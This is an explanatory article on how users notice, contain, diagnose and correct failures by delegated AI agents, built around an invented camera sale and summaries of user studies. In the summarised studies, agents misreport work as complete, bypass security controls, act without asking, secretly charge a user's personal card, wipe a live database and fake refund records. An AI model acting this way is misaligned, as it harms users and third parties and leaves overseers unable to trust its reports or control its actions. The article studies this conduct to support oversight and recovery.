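# Recovering alignment after an agent's first instructions fail

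## What it means for alignment to fail after delegation

A delegated agent is an AI system that acts on a person's behalf, with some freedom in how it does the task. People give such agents tasks in ordinary language, such as "book a flight", "fix this code" or "sell my old camera". The instructions are usually incomplete and sometimes wrong, and people often find that out only when the agent does something they did not want. Recovering alignment means getting the agent back to doing what the user wants after this happens. Often the user must first work out what she wants.

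In an invented case with illustrative figures, a woman who wants to sell a used camera tells an agent that she will accept no less than $300 and would rather meet the buyer than ship. A buyer in another city offers $340 if the camera is mailed tomorrow, and the agent accepts. The price is well above her minimum, and "would rather" is weaker than "must". But she had pictured handing the camera over in a café, and had never considered who would pay if the parcel went missing or whether she would trust a stranger she could not see. It is hard to say whether the agent disobeyed her, and she may not be sure herself.

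Misalignment here means a mismatch, not necessarily a hostile one, between what an agent does and what the person who delegated the task wants. The specification is everything she has told the agent about the task: the goal, the limits, her preferences, and when to ask. Hers consisted of two remarks, which did not cover the first unusual offer.

### The camera study

The setting comes from an interview study. Goyal, Chang and Terry (2024), in *Designing for Human-Agent Alignment*, wanted to know what people need to settle with an agent before it acts for them. They wrote prompts for seller agents and buyer agents, gave each side rules about price and shipping, and ran more than 30 simulated negotiations over a used Nikon camera. The prompts were fuller than the two remarks above. They covered price thresholds, the contents of the package, the wish to sell quickly, a duty to disclose that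 an agent was acting under human oversight, and permission to call the human in when needed. Six kinds of failure turned up all the same:

1. The agent stayed within its limits but negotiated badly.
2. It agreed to a price just below the minimum.
3. It invented a procedure, such as moving from the text chat to a phone call, or agreed to ship although the rules required a meeting in person.
4. It did something the rules neither listed nor forbade, such as dealing with a professional negotiator on the buyer's side.
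5. It stopped responding after the buyer disclosed that it was an agent too.
6. It opened a side channel to its own human to work out what to do next.

Ten people then read a transcript of each failure and said aloud what they thought of the agent's behaviour and what it could have done differently. Each session lasted 45 minutes. All ten knew the idea of an agent that performs tasks for people and had experienced an unsatisfactory negotiation on an online marketplace.

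It is debatable whether a private word with the seller counts as a failure, since the prompt allowed it. One participant objected only to not being consulted first about the phone call and the professional negotiator. Another called going below the asking price "breaking the rules and unacceptable", while a third found the agent's performance satisfactory because negotiation is malleable. Readers of the same transcript could therefore disagree about whether the agent had failed.

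Goyal and colleagues sorted the comments into six dimensions on which a person and an agent need to agree. Knowledge schema alignment concerns the facts the agent needs, such as scratches, the warranty, or whether the meeting place is near a subway stop. Several participants admitted they did not know which facts to supply. Autonomy and agency alignment concerns the limits within which the agent acts alone and how much leeway it has near them. Operational alignment and training concerns strategy and skill. Some participants wanted the price to move with demand, as it does on Airbnb, while others wanted the agent to tell them first what a fair price would be.

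Reputational heuristics alignment covers tone, promptness and keeping promises. Sellers collect ratings, and one participant dreaded having to back out of an agreement a bot had made in her name. Under ethics alignment, most participants thought the agent should disclose that it is a bot, but two worried that buyers would then probe it for weaknesses. Two also wanted agreement on when haggling is no longer worth the resources. The last dimension, human engagement, covers when the agent should contact its user and what the message should contain. One participant would want to take part in every conversation about selling a house, but would want much less involvement in selling a camera.

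All of the participants acknowledged that they found it hard to imagine the possible scenarios beforehand. This is a reason not to rely on the six dimensions as a checklist for writing better instructions, since a checklist does not help much with a situation nobody has thought of. The participants also pointed to a later need, which Goyal and colleagues put as a question: "How to align when initial alignment fails, and they better understand the problem space?"

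Goyal and colleagues leave that question open. They describe alignment as a process that runs over time and suggest that agents could learn from records of their own past behaviour. But their most concrete proposals apply before the negotiation starts, chiefly that the agent should take the initiative in raising likely cases with its user.

The evidence may also be too thin for later work to rely on heavily. Ten people took part, all employed in technology in the United States. The task was fictional, nobody stood to lose a camera or any money, and each negotiation was a single conversation, whereas a real seller may have several going at once. More importantly for recovery, the researchers wrote the instructions, the participants read about failures that had already happened, and nobody went on to correct an agent. The interviews therefore document what people say they would want from an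 agent, without observing anyone recover from a failure.

In a more recent trial, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models interviewed 69 of the company's employees for under ten minutes each about what they would sell and buy, then traded real belongings for them with no human intervention. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and participants were broadly satisfied. These volunteers were colleagues with a $100 budget from their employer, so the satisfaction may not carry over to strangers with more to lose. One participant ended up with a duplicate of a snowboard he already owned, a clear example of a gap in the specification leading to a real purchase because the agents couldn't check with him and he couldn't stop them.

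### Agreement on what, on how, and on whether it worked

"Alignment" covers several agreements, and the camera sale breaks only some of them. In *Interactive AI Alignment*, Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023) attach one kind of alignment to each step in an ordinary cycle of use: a person describes a desired outcome, the system works towards it, and the person assesses the result.

Specification alignment is agreement between person and agent on what the agent should achieve. In Terry and colleagues' account, the user supplies a specification or the system infers one, the user confirms that the system's interpretation matches her own, and she refines the specification until the match is good enough. This is separate from how well the system then executes. For example, an image generator can produce photorealistic pictures that omit what the user asked for.

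Process alignment is agreement on how the agent should do the task, including when it should act alone and when it should ask the user. Terry and colleagues stress control over the process, which they say implies some ability to watch it. Their examples are mostly about software, such as which code libraries an assistant may use. When to ask the user matters much more when the agent deals with other people.

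They call the assessing step evaluation alignment, meaning help for the user in judging the output. They separate verification (does this meet my objective?) from comprehension (do I understand what I have been given?). Comprehension is the more demanding of the two. An earlier version of the paper, which Goyal and colleagues cite, used the name "evaluation support". A person who delegates to an agent also needs to check its conduct, so evaluation here means checking whether both the result and the conduct are what she wanted. For example, a seller who receives only the message "Sold for $340" can check the price but not how the agent behaved.

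Terry and colleagues point out that a user and an agent can agree on what to do and how to do it before, during or after the action. Agreeing afterwards can be efficient when editing the result takes no more effort than editing the request, as sometimes happens with generated code. But they say the user should be able to check first if an action is costly, has safety implications or cannot be undone. The promise to ship the camera falls between these cases. The seller can still cancel, but the buyer may then leave her a bad rating.

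Long and Chilton (2026), in *SPEAR*, keep this framework and extend it over repeated use. The name stands for five parts:

- Specification: how people express intent and reach a shared understanding with the agent.
- Process: how the agent decides when to act, ask, defer or pause.
- Evaluation: how people and agents agree on what counts as success.
- Adaptation: what the agent should carry forward from past interactions, and what it should leave behind.
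- Recalibration: how people update their trust, expectations and behaviour as they learn what the agent can and cannot do.

They define alignment to include repair and treat it as an interaction that continues for as long as the agent is in use. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to book a conference flight. The company payment account has expired, so the agent pays with the user's saved personal card and reports only that it has booked the flight. She gets the flight she asked for, but the agent has treated permission to book as permission to choose who pays, and it did not tell her that it had charged her card. In a related example, she approves her own card for one trip. When the agent proposes it again, she accepts for convenience, and the workaround becomes a habit.

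*SPEAR* is a position paper, so examples like these illustrate its argument without testing it, but its outlook is no longer unusual. *DoubleAgents* (2025) treats alignment as something users keep working on as they refine coordination policies, email tone and stopping conditions. *OptAgent* (2026), on agents that help run buildings, draws on the six dimensions from the camera study and describes users gradually learning to give clearer goals and constraints.

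### Problem space and common ground

The open question in the camera study depends on the phrase "problem space", which comes from the psychology of problem solving. *Human Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell's account of the theory as of 1970, distinguishes the task environment, which is the problem as an all-knowing observer would describe it, from the problem space, which is the problem as a particular person represents it in order to work on it. Each point in the problem space is a state of knowledge, an operator leads from one state to another, and solving the problem means searching for a state that contains the answer.

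How hard a problem is to solve depends greatly on how it is represented. Simon and Newell give the example of a knockout tennis tournament with 109 entrants, where the organisers want the pairings that require the fewest matches. There are too many possible draws to search through them all. But since each match eliminates exactly one player, the organisers can work out without searching that every draw takes 108 matches.

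Simon and Newell could not say where a person's problem space comes from, and admitted that their answers about representation were only "fragmentary and conjectural." About four decades later, Ohlsson (2012) still judged the theory seriously incomplete and proposed five narrower research questions about the origin of problem spaces and search strategies.

For a delegated task, the term "problem space" is used more loosely to mean the situations the task can lead to, the actions available in each, and what the person would want there. This sense adds what the person wants because they may not know it in advance. The tennis organisers know what would count as a solution, but the camera seller may have no view about posting a camera to a stranger until a stranger asks. People's standards for a good result can also shift as they judge actual results, which is known as criteria drift. The distant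 buyer was always in the task environment, but he was missing from the seller's problem space, so none of her instructions could deal with him.

Even what she does know helps only if the agent knows it too and understands it as she meant it. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) describe common ground as mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions, which both parties know they share. They call the process of adding to it grounding. Understanding is never perfect, so people settle for a level that is "sufficient for current purposes". To judge whether they have reached it, they usually look for positive evidence, such as a nod, an "uh huh", continued attention or a next remark that fits, rather than taking the absence of complaint as proof. When Groucho Marx says that he wants Chico to meet Mr Jones, Chico agrees but shows that he has misunderstood by asking where he should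 meet him.

An agent that replies "Understood, I'll sell your camera" has acknowledged the instruction, but it would use the same words whichever way it had interpreted "would rather". The seller would learn much more from a fitting next move. But a delegated agent's next move is often an action in the world, so her first good evidence of how it interpreted her instruction may be a promise it has made to somebody else.

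Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* that a user who states a goal also needs a way to verify how the agent interpreted it. They say the user has to convey the goal, the preferences the agent should respect, and what it should do differently next time. They deliberately use "common ground" to mean only working agreement about the task, which is all the camera case requires, and they don't claim that agents understand things as people do.

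### Updating on evidence

An agent's interpretation of something its user said can be called a reading, and a reading may be wrong. Bayesian updating is the standard rule for shifting confidence between readings when evidence comes in. Start with a probability for each reading. Multiply it by the probability of seeing this evidence if that reading were correct. Then divide each result by their sum, so that the new probabilities add up to one. In symbols, for a reading R and evidence E:

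P(R | E) = P(E | R) × P(R) / P(E)

Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that "would rather meet than ship" has two possible readings. On the firm reading, the seller will never ship. On the soft reading, a good price can change her mind. The firm reading starts with a probability of 40% and the soft reading with 60%. The seller then sees the $340 deal and objects. The probability that she would object is 0.9 if the firm reading is right and 0.3 if the soft one is, since she might dislike this deal for some other reason. Her objection therefore raises the probability of the firm reading to (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.36 / 0.54, or about 67%.

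One objection has shifted confidence considerably between the two readings without settling which is right. Both may be wrong. Perhaps she would happily ship, but only to buyers with good ratings. Updating can weigh only the readings someone has thought of, so if this one is right but not on the list, the calculation will keep dividing all its confidence between two wrong answers, however much evidence arrives.

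### A narrower problem than giving a model good values

Much of what people call AI alignment concerns training. Developers collect human judgments or written principles and use them to adjust a model before release, so that it follows instructions and avoids harm across millions of conversations. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) describes the dominant methods as things developers do to the model, which makes it natural to test only the model and give it all the credit for the result. Recovery after delegation concerns one person, one task and an agent already at work. A model with good general values could still have accepted the $340, because training on what people in general want doesn't reveal whether this seller minds posting her camera.

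The separation is imperfect. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature review, concludes that aligning an AI system with human values is itself an interactive process in which people and agents adapt to each other. If thousands of sellers find that the same model ships goods against their wishes, the fault probably lies in the model or the product, and its developer must also work to recover alignment.

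Recovery has a natural order for either party: notice, limit damage, diagnose, learn, correct, retain. The seller has to notice that her agent has promised to post the camera, ideally before the buyer pays. She should then put the shipment on hold to limit the damage, because the buyer is waiting and explanations can come later. Next she has to diagnose the failure, since her complaint fits several causes. The agent may have taken her preference as a soft one, lost track of it during the negotiation, or been right about a preference that she has only now discovered to be firm. She also has to learn from the offer that a sale can involve distant buyers, postage and lost parcels, and work out what she wants in each case. She can correct the agent only after these steps, by giving it new instructions, starting again, or finishing the sale herself. If she means to use it for the tripod next month,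 she will want it to retain the correction and apply it only where it fits. Real cases will return to earlier steps, for example when a correction fails and shows that the diagnosis was wrong.

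## Noticing the failure and limiting the damage

The seller can put the shipment on hold only if she knows about it. She isn't following the chat, because she delegated the sale so that she wouldn't have to. She will find out if the buyer writes to ask for a tracking number or if she happens to open the conversation. If she gets only the agent's message "Sold for $340", she may not learn about the shipping until the buyer complains that nothing has arrived.

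### What users report and what they forget

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) catalogued failures of this kind from users' accounts. They collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities, most of them about coding or running language models. They counted a post if it described an agent handling a delegated task in a way its user did not expect. This included an agent that solved a problem but edited files the user had told it to leave alone, but not one that simply wasn't good enough to solve the problem. The rule would also exclude one of the six failures in the camera study, in which an agent negotiates badly within its limits.

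The researchers read posts until they had 15 failures from each community and sorted these 120 into draft categories. They then had a language model search larger and larger samples for failures that fitted none of these categories, which added six more categories. Finally, a model labelled the whole collection and found 4,367 posts describing 6,623 failures, in 23 categories and seven groups.

| Group | Share of failures | What the agent does |
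|---|---|---|
| Termination and resource failure | 29.0% | Runs on without progress (15.4%), spends too much time or money, or stops too early |
| Adherence failure | 26.8% | Breaks an explicit instruction (13.0%), departs from the agreed plan (11.5%), plans badly, or keeps to a plan that events have overtaken |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Reports actions it never took (10.3%), or misstates its files, tools or sources |
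| Autonomy boundary failure | 15.7% | Takes on work outside the task (7.5%), takes consequential steps without asking (4.2%), bypasses security controls, asks needlessly, leaves its assigned role, or gives helper agents too much power |
| Social norm violation | 6.8% | Sounds too certain, gives in to the user against the evidence, flatters, or marks its own work too generously |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | Discloses data to people or tools that should not have it |
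| Deceptive optimization | 1.9% | Passes the check but misses the point of the task |

Agreeing to post the camera would fall under consequential steps without asking. Accepting less than $300 would break an explicit instruction.

The shares describe what people post, which is a poor guide to how often agents fail. People write about what infuriates or amuses them, like the agent that "apologized 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times." The figure of 4,367 out of 163,487 isn't a failure rate either, because many posts don't recount a task, and the model missed about a third of what it should have found in a test against human labels. The worst gap for someone trying to notice failures is that users don't post about failures they never discover. Mittal and colleagues accept most of this and use Reddit only to find out what kinds of failure exist.

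To learn how common and how serious the failures are, the researchers asked 73 people who use agents often, 45% of them software engineers, about their experiences. Each participant first described a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 recalled a specific delegation failure, and their accounts covered 14 of the 23 categories. Each participant then read short scenarios illustrating five categories and said whether the same thing had happened to them. With this prompting, at least one person reported a failure in every category. Of the 16 people who read about agents that flatter or over-apologise, 13 had encountered one, though nobody had mentioned it unprompted.

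Across the 23 categories, how often people recalled a failure unaided had no relation to how many recognised it from a scenario. The rank correlation (rho), which runs from −1 for exactly opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, was −0.06. This compares categories and doesn't measure how good any one person's memory is. It suggests that "Did anything go wrong?" is a weak question to ask a user, or for a user to ask herself. Specific questions such as "Did it agree to ship?" and "Did it accept less than $300?" are better, but someone has to think of them.

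Participants rated each failure from 1 to 5 for severity and for how easy it was to notice. The most worrying result is that they rated the more severe categories as harder to notice (rho = −0.61). Bypassing security controls had the highest average severity, at 4.24, and was among the harder categories to notice, along with taking consequential steps without asking and falsely reporting work as complete. Wrongly denying having a tool scored only 1.83 for severity.

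That correlation is limited evidence because it rests on 23 averages, each from 14 to 17 people, and people may simply assume that whatever happens out of sight is serious. The ratings also mix real and imagined incidents, since participants who had experienced a failure rated their own incident and the rest rated an imagined one. Those with experience found the failures less severe and easier to notice, but they could only recall incidents they had noticed. Only 1 of 14 participants had experienced an exposure of information. Such exposures may be rare or may usually go unnoticed, and surveying users can't establish which.

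### Finding the error in the agent's record

Many agents now let users stop them, edit their plans or take over halfway. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) points out that users have to find and define a problem before they can use any of these controls to correct it. The paper reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and displays its plan, a description of each action, and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

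In the first study, participants set the agent three tasks at once, as a busy user might. Together, participants and the agent got one of nine completed pizza orders wrong, five of ten tuna recipe collections, and ten of twelve calculations of what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Half the aquarium attempts went wrong because the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants affected noticed. Another participant saw that the agent was not on the official website and decided to trust it anyway. In the one failed pizza order, the agent's log listed three items added to the cart, but the cart in the browser held two, and the participant believed the log.

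Participants found the full record long and repetitive, so in the second study the researchers tried three shorter displays and asked people to judge finished answers. People recognized 39% of the wrong answers as wrong with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a summary that cited its evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The questions differed between displays, so the ranking is only suggestive. The reasons people gave are more useful. Several accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps looked reasonable or resembled the ones they would have taken. However, an agent can carry out a step of a sensible plan badly, and a summary of the plan hides the mistake.

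The final study tested a new display that linked the checklist to the detailed record. Twelve new people judged four answers with it and four with the ordinary display, and half of the answers were wrong. When they caught an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the old. Overall accuracy was similar, at 77% with the new display and 73% with the old. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, but their confidence in those answers was higher with the new one, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. With so few people, these estimates are rough, and the difference in speed could be due to chance.

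Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements raised people's confidence. They had filled in the checklist by hand from the agent's reasoning, so participants saw a tick even when the agent wrongly believed it had met a requirement. The new display made the agent's account quicker to read but added no independent check on it.

### Evidence, summaries and the price of checking

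An agent's summary comes from the same process that produced the failure. If the agent has misread an instruction, its summary will probably contain the same misreading, and it may report success without intending to deceive. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that the seller is 90% confident that a sale went as she wanted, and that her agent reports success after 95% of good sales and 80% of bad ones. By the updating rule set out earlier, a report of success raises her confidence to (0.9 × 0.95) / (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.8), or about 91%, so she has learned almost nothing from it. The marketplace's own record of the accepted offer, with the price and the delivery method, would show her whether the sale went as she wanted.

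Mittal and colleagues' study includes a scenario, written by a model from real reports, in which an agent lost access to the payment service while processing customer refunds. It began writing the refunds straight into the company's database, where they looked complete although no customer received any money. The false record lasted until the user found it in a routine audit. The database couldn't show whether customers had been paid, because the agent had written the entries itself, but the payment service's records could have. Mittal and colleagues therefore recommend that products show users evidence from the system itself, such as screenshots or short replays.

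Such evidence has gaps too. In the recipe task, the agent mostly failed because it did not scroll down to a section it should have read, and a screenshot of what it did see looks fine. A user who wants to know whether the agent missed something may have to search for herself, redoing work she had delegated.

Constant checking takes time and attention. One Reddit user in Mittal and colleagues' collection watched over most of an agent's actions and found that the job took several times longer than doing it alone. In the oversight studies, people wanted to do something else while the slow agent worked, and said they would check everyday tasks less carefully than they had in the laboratory. If an agent asks permission for every step, the person still has to check each one, and someone who has approved a hundred harmless requests may well approve the harmful one that follows.

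The seller can roughly calculate when a check is worth making. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that reading through a negotiation takes her ten minutes, which she values at $5, and that she catches half the errors in it. If one negotiation in twenty contains an error that would cost her $60, a check saves her 0.05 × 0.5 × $60 = $1.50 on average, so she should skip it. If the agent is about to accept an offer unlike anything she described, the chance of an error may be one in four. The same check would then save her $7.50 on average, which makes it worth her time.

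This favours checking the agent's commitments, such as accepting an offer, sending money or giving out an address, and leaving most of its other messages unchecked. But if the agent decides what counts as a commitment, a misreading can cause a mistake and also prevent the alert. It is safer for the alert to come from outside the agent. In the camera example, an automatic email from the marketplace whenever her account accepts an offer would be enough, and would take her almost no effort.

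### Pause, save the record, then undo

An action is reversible if somebody can undo it with no more trouble or expense than the user would accept. This depends on the circumstances as much as on the action. Deleting a file, for example, is reversible if there is a backup. In another of the scenarios, an agent wiped every record from a live database after saying that it would do nothing destructive without asking, and the user lost all of the data. Actions that involve other people are harder to reverse than they look, because people who have read a message can still remember it after it is deleted.

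Terry and colleagues want users to be able to check irreversible actions beforehand. The distinction between reversible and irreversible actions also matters once something has gone wrong, because the user's first task is then to find and prevent the next step she could not undo. For the seller, that step is handing over the parcel.

She should pause the agent by taking away its ability to act, for example by disconnecting it from the marketplace account. A typed request to stop is less reliable, as shown by the agent that tried to stop itself 294 times. She should also look for anything that will continue without the agent, such as a scheduled message or a booked courier. Silence can also do harm, so she might write to the buyer herself to say that she needs to check something and will reply tonight.

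Before undoing anything, the seller should save the conversation, the agent's log, the listing, and her instructions as they stood when the agent acted. She will need this record to find the cause, and perhaps to settle a dispute, and repairs can destroy it. One participant in Mittal and colleagues' study found that an agent had changed more code than the task needed, used the version-control program Git to list every change, then discarded them all and redid the small fix by hand. The participant was right to look first, but may have had no other copy of what the agent did after discarding the changes. A user can lose the record in the same way by restarting a conversation or deleting an embarrassing message. When harm is growing quickly, stopping it matters more than saving a full record. If an agent has posted customers' names in public, for example, the user should save only a screenshot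 and take the names down at once.

Then she can restore what she can. Where she can't, she can compensate whoever bore the loss with money, a replacement, or at least a prompt and honest explanation. People tend to skip this step when the damage falls on somebody else. A refund balances the seller's accounts, but the buyer has still lost the afternoon he spent travelling to collect a camera.

### Having the agent repair the damage

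An agent can often carry out these repairs faster than its user can. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, call the task harm recovery and define it as steering an agent from a harmful state back to a safe one in line with human preferences. A state here is the condition of a computer system: its files, running programs and so on. A recovery τ is a sequence of actions and the states they lead to, ending in a final state s_T. A function R scores how well people would like the whole sequence. The best recovery policy π* is then the one with the highest expected score among those that end in a safe state:

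π* = arg max E[R(τ)], subject to s_T ∈ S_safe

The formula requires the agent to end up safe, but how well it gets there is a matter of degree. "Safe" means that the agent has reduced or repaired the original harm as far as possible. A safe state may therefore differ from the one before the accident and include damage that nobody can undo.

To find out what people value in a recovery, Li and colleagues had a model write 775 scenarios in which a computer agent had done harm, with competing recovery plans. Twenty people with programming skills compared pairs of plans and explained their choices. From the explanations the researchers drew up a rubric with eight scales:

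- comprehensiveness, or how much of the harm the plan deals with
- focus on the core problem
- likelihood of success
- speed
- long-term resolution, or preventing a repeat
- avoidance of new harms
- communication with the people affected
- autonomy, or respect for the user's choices

Another 230 people then used the rubric to rate pairs of plans and picked the plan they would want if the harm had happened to them, which gave 1,150 judgments. With the other ratings held fixed, each extra point for speed raised the odds that a judge would pick a plan by about 29%, each extra point for focus raised them by about 28%, and each extra point for comprehensiveness lowered them by about 27%. The other five scales had no reliable effect overall, which is a little alarming because one of them was the avoidance of new harms. The weight judges gave to each scale also varied by context. For example, they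 gave more weight to communication and to the user's choices in scenarios about mental health support.

These preferences fit the advice to stop the damage first and be thorough later, though they come from written plans for invented accidents. Two people rated each of 150 pairs, and they agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (Cohen's kappa was 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). An agent that has learned the average preference may therefore plan a recovery that its user dislikes. It would do better to contain the harm at once if it can do so reversibly, and ask the user about the rest.

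Li and colleagues also built BackBench, a set of 50 recovery tasks on simulated Linux desktops. In one, an agent has shared a spreadsheet of sensitive employee data in a public channel instead of the accounting team's private one. The agent has to delete the message, check who still has access, post the file in the right place and explain the mistake. The tasks cover five kinds of harm (to availability, finances, data integrity and security, plus deliberate misuse) and allow either 15 or 50 steps.

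The researchers compared three versions of an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025. The plain version attempted the repair directly. The other two first wrote several recovery plans and carried out the best one. In one version, a second model chose the plan by applying the rubric, and in the other, a small model trained on the 1,150 judgments chose it. People then watched videos of the repairs in pairs and said which agent had done better. On a scale like that of chess ratings, the version with the trained model scored 120 points above the plain agent, which means viewers would prefer it about two times in three. The version with the rubric scored 75 points above the plain agent, and viewers would prefer it about three times in five. The advantage was clearest in the tasks with only 15 steps.

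That is a real but relative improvement, because one repair can be preferred to another even when neither makes the system safe. Li and colleagues don't report how many of the 50 tasks ended well. Each agent also began with a description of the harm it had to repair, so it didn't have to notice the harm itself, which is the hard part for most users. Everything outside the computer was simulated, so no real person had to accept the repair.

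### A promise below the seller's limit

Suppose the agent makes a different mistake and promises a local buyer the camera for $280, which is $20 below the seller's minimum. The buyer will collect it on Saturday. The seller has disconnected the agent and saved the chat, and she can now honour the promise, try to renegotiate, or withdraw.

The figures that follow are illustrative. She thinks another buyer would pay $310, but that finding one would cost her $10 in time and trouble. If she explains the mistake and asks for $300, there is a 40% chance that the current buyer agrees. If he refuses, she will still sell him the camera for $280. The risk of a bad review is zero if she honours the deal, 10% if she asks for more, and 50% if she withdraws. A bad review would cost her r dollars in future sales.

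| Choice | What she can expect | Best for her if a bad review costs |
|---|---|---|
| Honour the promise | $280 | more than $80 |
| Ask for $300, accept $280 if refused | 0.4 × $300 + 0.6 × $280 − 0.1r = $288 − 0.1r | between $30 and $80 |
| Withdraw and find another buyer | $310 − $10 − 0.5r = $300 − 0.5r | less than $30 |

Withdrawing would make the most money for somebody who is clearing out a cupboard and may never sell anything again, but somebody who sells equipment every week should probably accept the $20 loss. The size of the mistake also matters. If the agent had promised the camera for $150, she would do better to withdraw than to honour the promise, unless a bad review cost her more than $300. She may also find that she is happy with $280 from a pleasant buyer on Saturday, in which case there is little left to repair.

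The calculation counts the buyer only as a possible source of bad reviews. He relied on a promise made in her name and may have turned down another camera because of it. If she withdraws, she owes him at least an early and honest message, and his fare if he has already bought a ticket. Before withdrawing, she should check the marketplace's rules, which may treat an accepted offer as a completed sale.

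Whichever she chooses, she should write to him herself, because the agent that went below $300 may not have understood the limit. She should also read its other open conversations before reconnecting it, since it may have offered the same camera to somebody else for $270.

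## Finding out what went wrong

The seller has put the shipment on hold and saved the chat. She can't work out what to fix from her complaint, "I didn't want to post it", because several faults could have led to the same sale. Wolff, de Boer and colleagues give a smaller example in *Interactive Explanations to Resolve Misalignments in Behaviour Support Agents*. An agent recommends a run, and its user says he doesn't want to go because it is raining. The agent may not have known about the rain, or the user may avoid running in the rain when he can, or he may never do it. If he only prefers to stay dry but the agent records that he never runs in the rain, it will stop suggesting runs he would have agreed to.

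### Five causes and how to tell them apart

Five causes are worth separating because they call for different remedies. The examples in the table are variations on the camera sale.

| Cause | Example | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap: the specification didn't cover the case | She never mentioned buyers in other cities | Look for anything in the instructions that settles the case | Decide what she wants there and add it |
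| Mistaken instruction: it was clear but wrong | She set a minimum of $300 for a camera that sells for $450 | Ask whether she would still object if the agent had followed her words exactly | Check the facts, then change the instruction |
| Misreading: the agent took it to mean something else | She meant "would rather meet" as a condition, and the agent recorded a mild preference | Give the agent a new case that the instruction settles, and compare its answer with hers | Correct the reading and try another case |
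| Ignored instruction: the agent had it right and didn't follow it | The agent's plan included "no shipping", and it agreed to ship | Look for a correct statement of the rule in the agent's record before the breach | Block the action or require her approval |
| Change: her wishes or the circumstances moved on | She was happy to post the camera until a friend's parcel went missing | Ask whether the same result would have suited her on the day she gave the instruction | Give the new instruction and withdraw the old one |

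The person who wrote the instructions should start by rereading them, which takes a minute and doesn't depend on anything the agent tells her. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) gives another reason to start there, which is that a model given an ambiguous prompt tends to pick one interpretation without asking. Its later steps then look logical, and people blame its reasoning for a fault in the prompt.

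If the instructions don't settle the case, filling the gap should help, though perhaps less than she hopes. *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared code that models wrote from more and less complete specifications. With unstructured specifications, the code failed an average of 21.54 of 33 hidden tests. With specifications that set out the constraints in full, it still failed an average of 11.38, or about a third.

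If it's unclear whether her wording settles the case, she can present the same offer several times to a copy of the agent that has her original instructions but no access to the marketplace. If the copy accepts twice and declines three times, her instructions probably don't settle the case. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) uses this kind of divergence between runs to find where a prompt doesn't determine what an agent should do. Consistent answers are weaker evidence that the instructions do settle it, since a model may fill the same gap in the same way every time.

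A mistaken instruction is harder for the user to spot because the agent did what she asked, and the agent may not spot it either. *BASIS* (2026) reports 47 coding sessions in which annotators found that following the developer's request literally would not have met the needs of the task. Agents followed the request literally in 46.8% of these sessions. In 34.0% they asked a question but accepted the developer's mistaken assumption, and in only 19.1% did they recognise the problem and act on it. A clarifying question from the agent therefore doesn't guarantee that the instruction is sound. Demanding stricter obedience would make agents fail this way more reliably. *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems* (2025) separates wrong facts in a prompt from unclear wording, and recommends verifying the content when the facts are wrong and rephrasing it when the wording is unclear.

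Wolff and colleagues propose a dialogue for finding a misreading. The agent states the goal, action and circumstances behind its recommendation, and the user picks out what it got wrong. The agent then traces that item to a stored fact, a ranking of preferences, or an assumption whose conditions it thought were unmet, and asks for a correction. They haven't yet tried this with users, and the dialogue requires an agent that reasons from explicit rules it can display. A language model's explanation is newly generated text that may not match whatever produced the action. The seller will learn more from a test case, such as an offer of $400 from a buyer who wants the camera posted. She should run it on a fresh copy of the agent, because the one she complained to will probably say it will never post anything.

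When a user's wishes change, it is easy to mistake the agent's behavior for disobedience. In *AI Alignment Dialogues*, Chen, Tielman and colleagues (2023) describe a man who gives a support agent his exercise schedule and later tires of it. The agent keeps reminding him, as he asked. When he complains, it first asks whether he has lost the motivation to exercise, but he only wants more variety. The seller may also find that she has formed a preference for the first time, as people often do during a task, rather than changed her mind.

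Telling an agent about a change may not be enough to make the agent act on it. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied "intent drift", in which wishes that a user has withdrawn still influence the result. Over 627 test cases, the average task score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the conversations contained more withdrawn and outdated information. A system that wrote out the requirements still in force before answering partly corrected the problem, raising the score from 0.367 to 0.467 on a separate test. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) distinguishes between adding a detail, revising an earlier one, and moving on to a related task. After a revision, the agent has to discard the old detail as well as learn the new one, so the seller should name the instruction that no longer applies.

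### Causes in 20,574 coding sessions

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, provide evidence on how common some of these causes are. They collected 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software repositories, from September 2024 to April 2026, in which developers worked with agents such as Cursor and Claude Code. They used a language model, GPT-5.4, to read each session as a whole and pick out episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or pushed back. In a second pass, the model rejected almost half of them, mostly because the log lacked evidence or the developer hadn't objected, which left 16,118 episodes. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

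The model then gave each episode one or two causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Cause in the study | Share of episodes | Nearest of the five causes |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to follow a clearly received instruction | 36.49% | Ignored instruction |
| Impossible to determine from the log | 26.85% | Unknown |
| Underspecified, ambiguous or inconsistent instruction | 15.36% | Gap |
| Acting before learning enough about the project | 11.11% | None |
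| Doing more than the developer asked | 9.47% | Gap or misreading |
| Losing earlier context | 4.30% | Ignored instruction |
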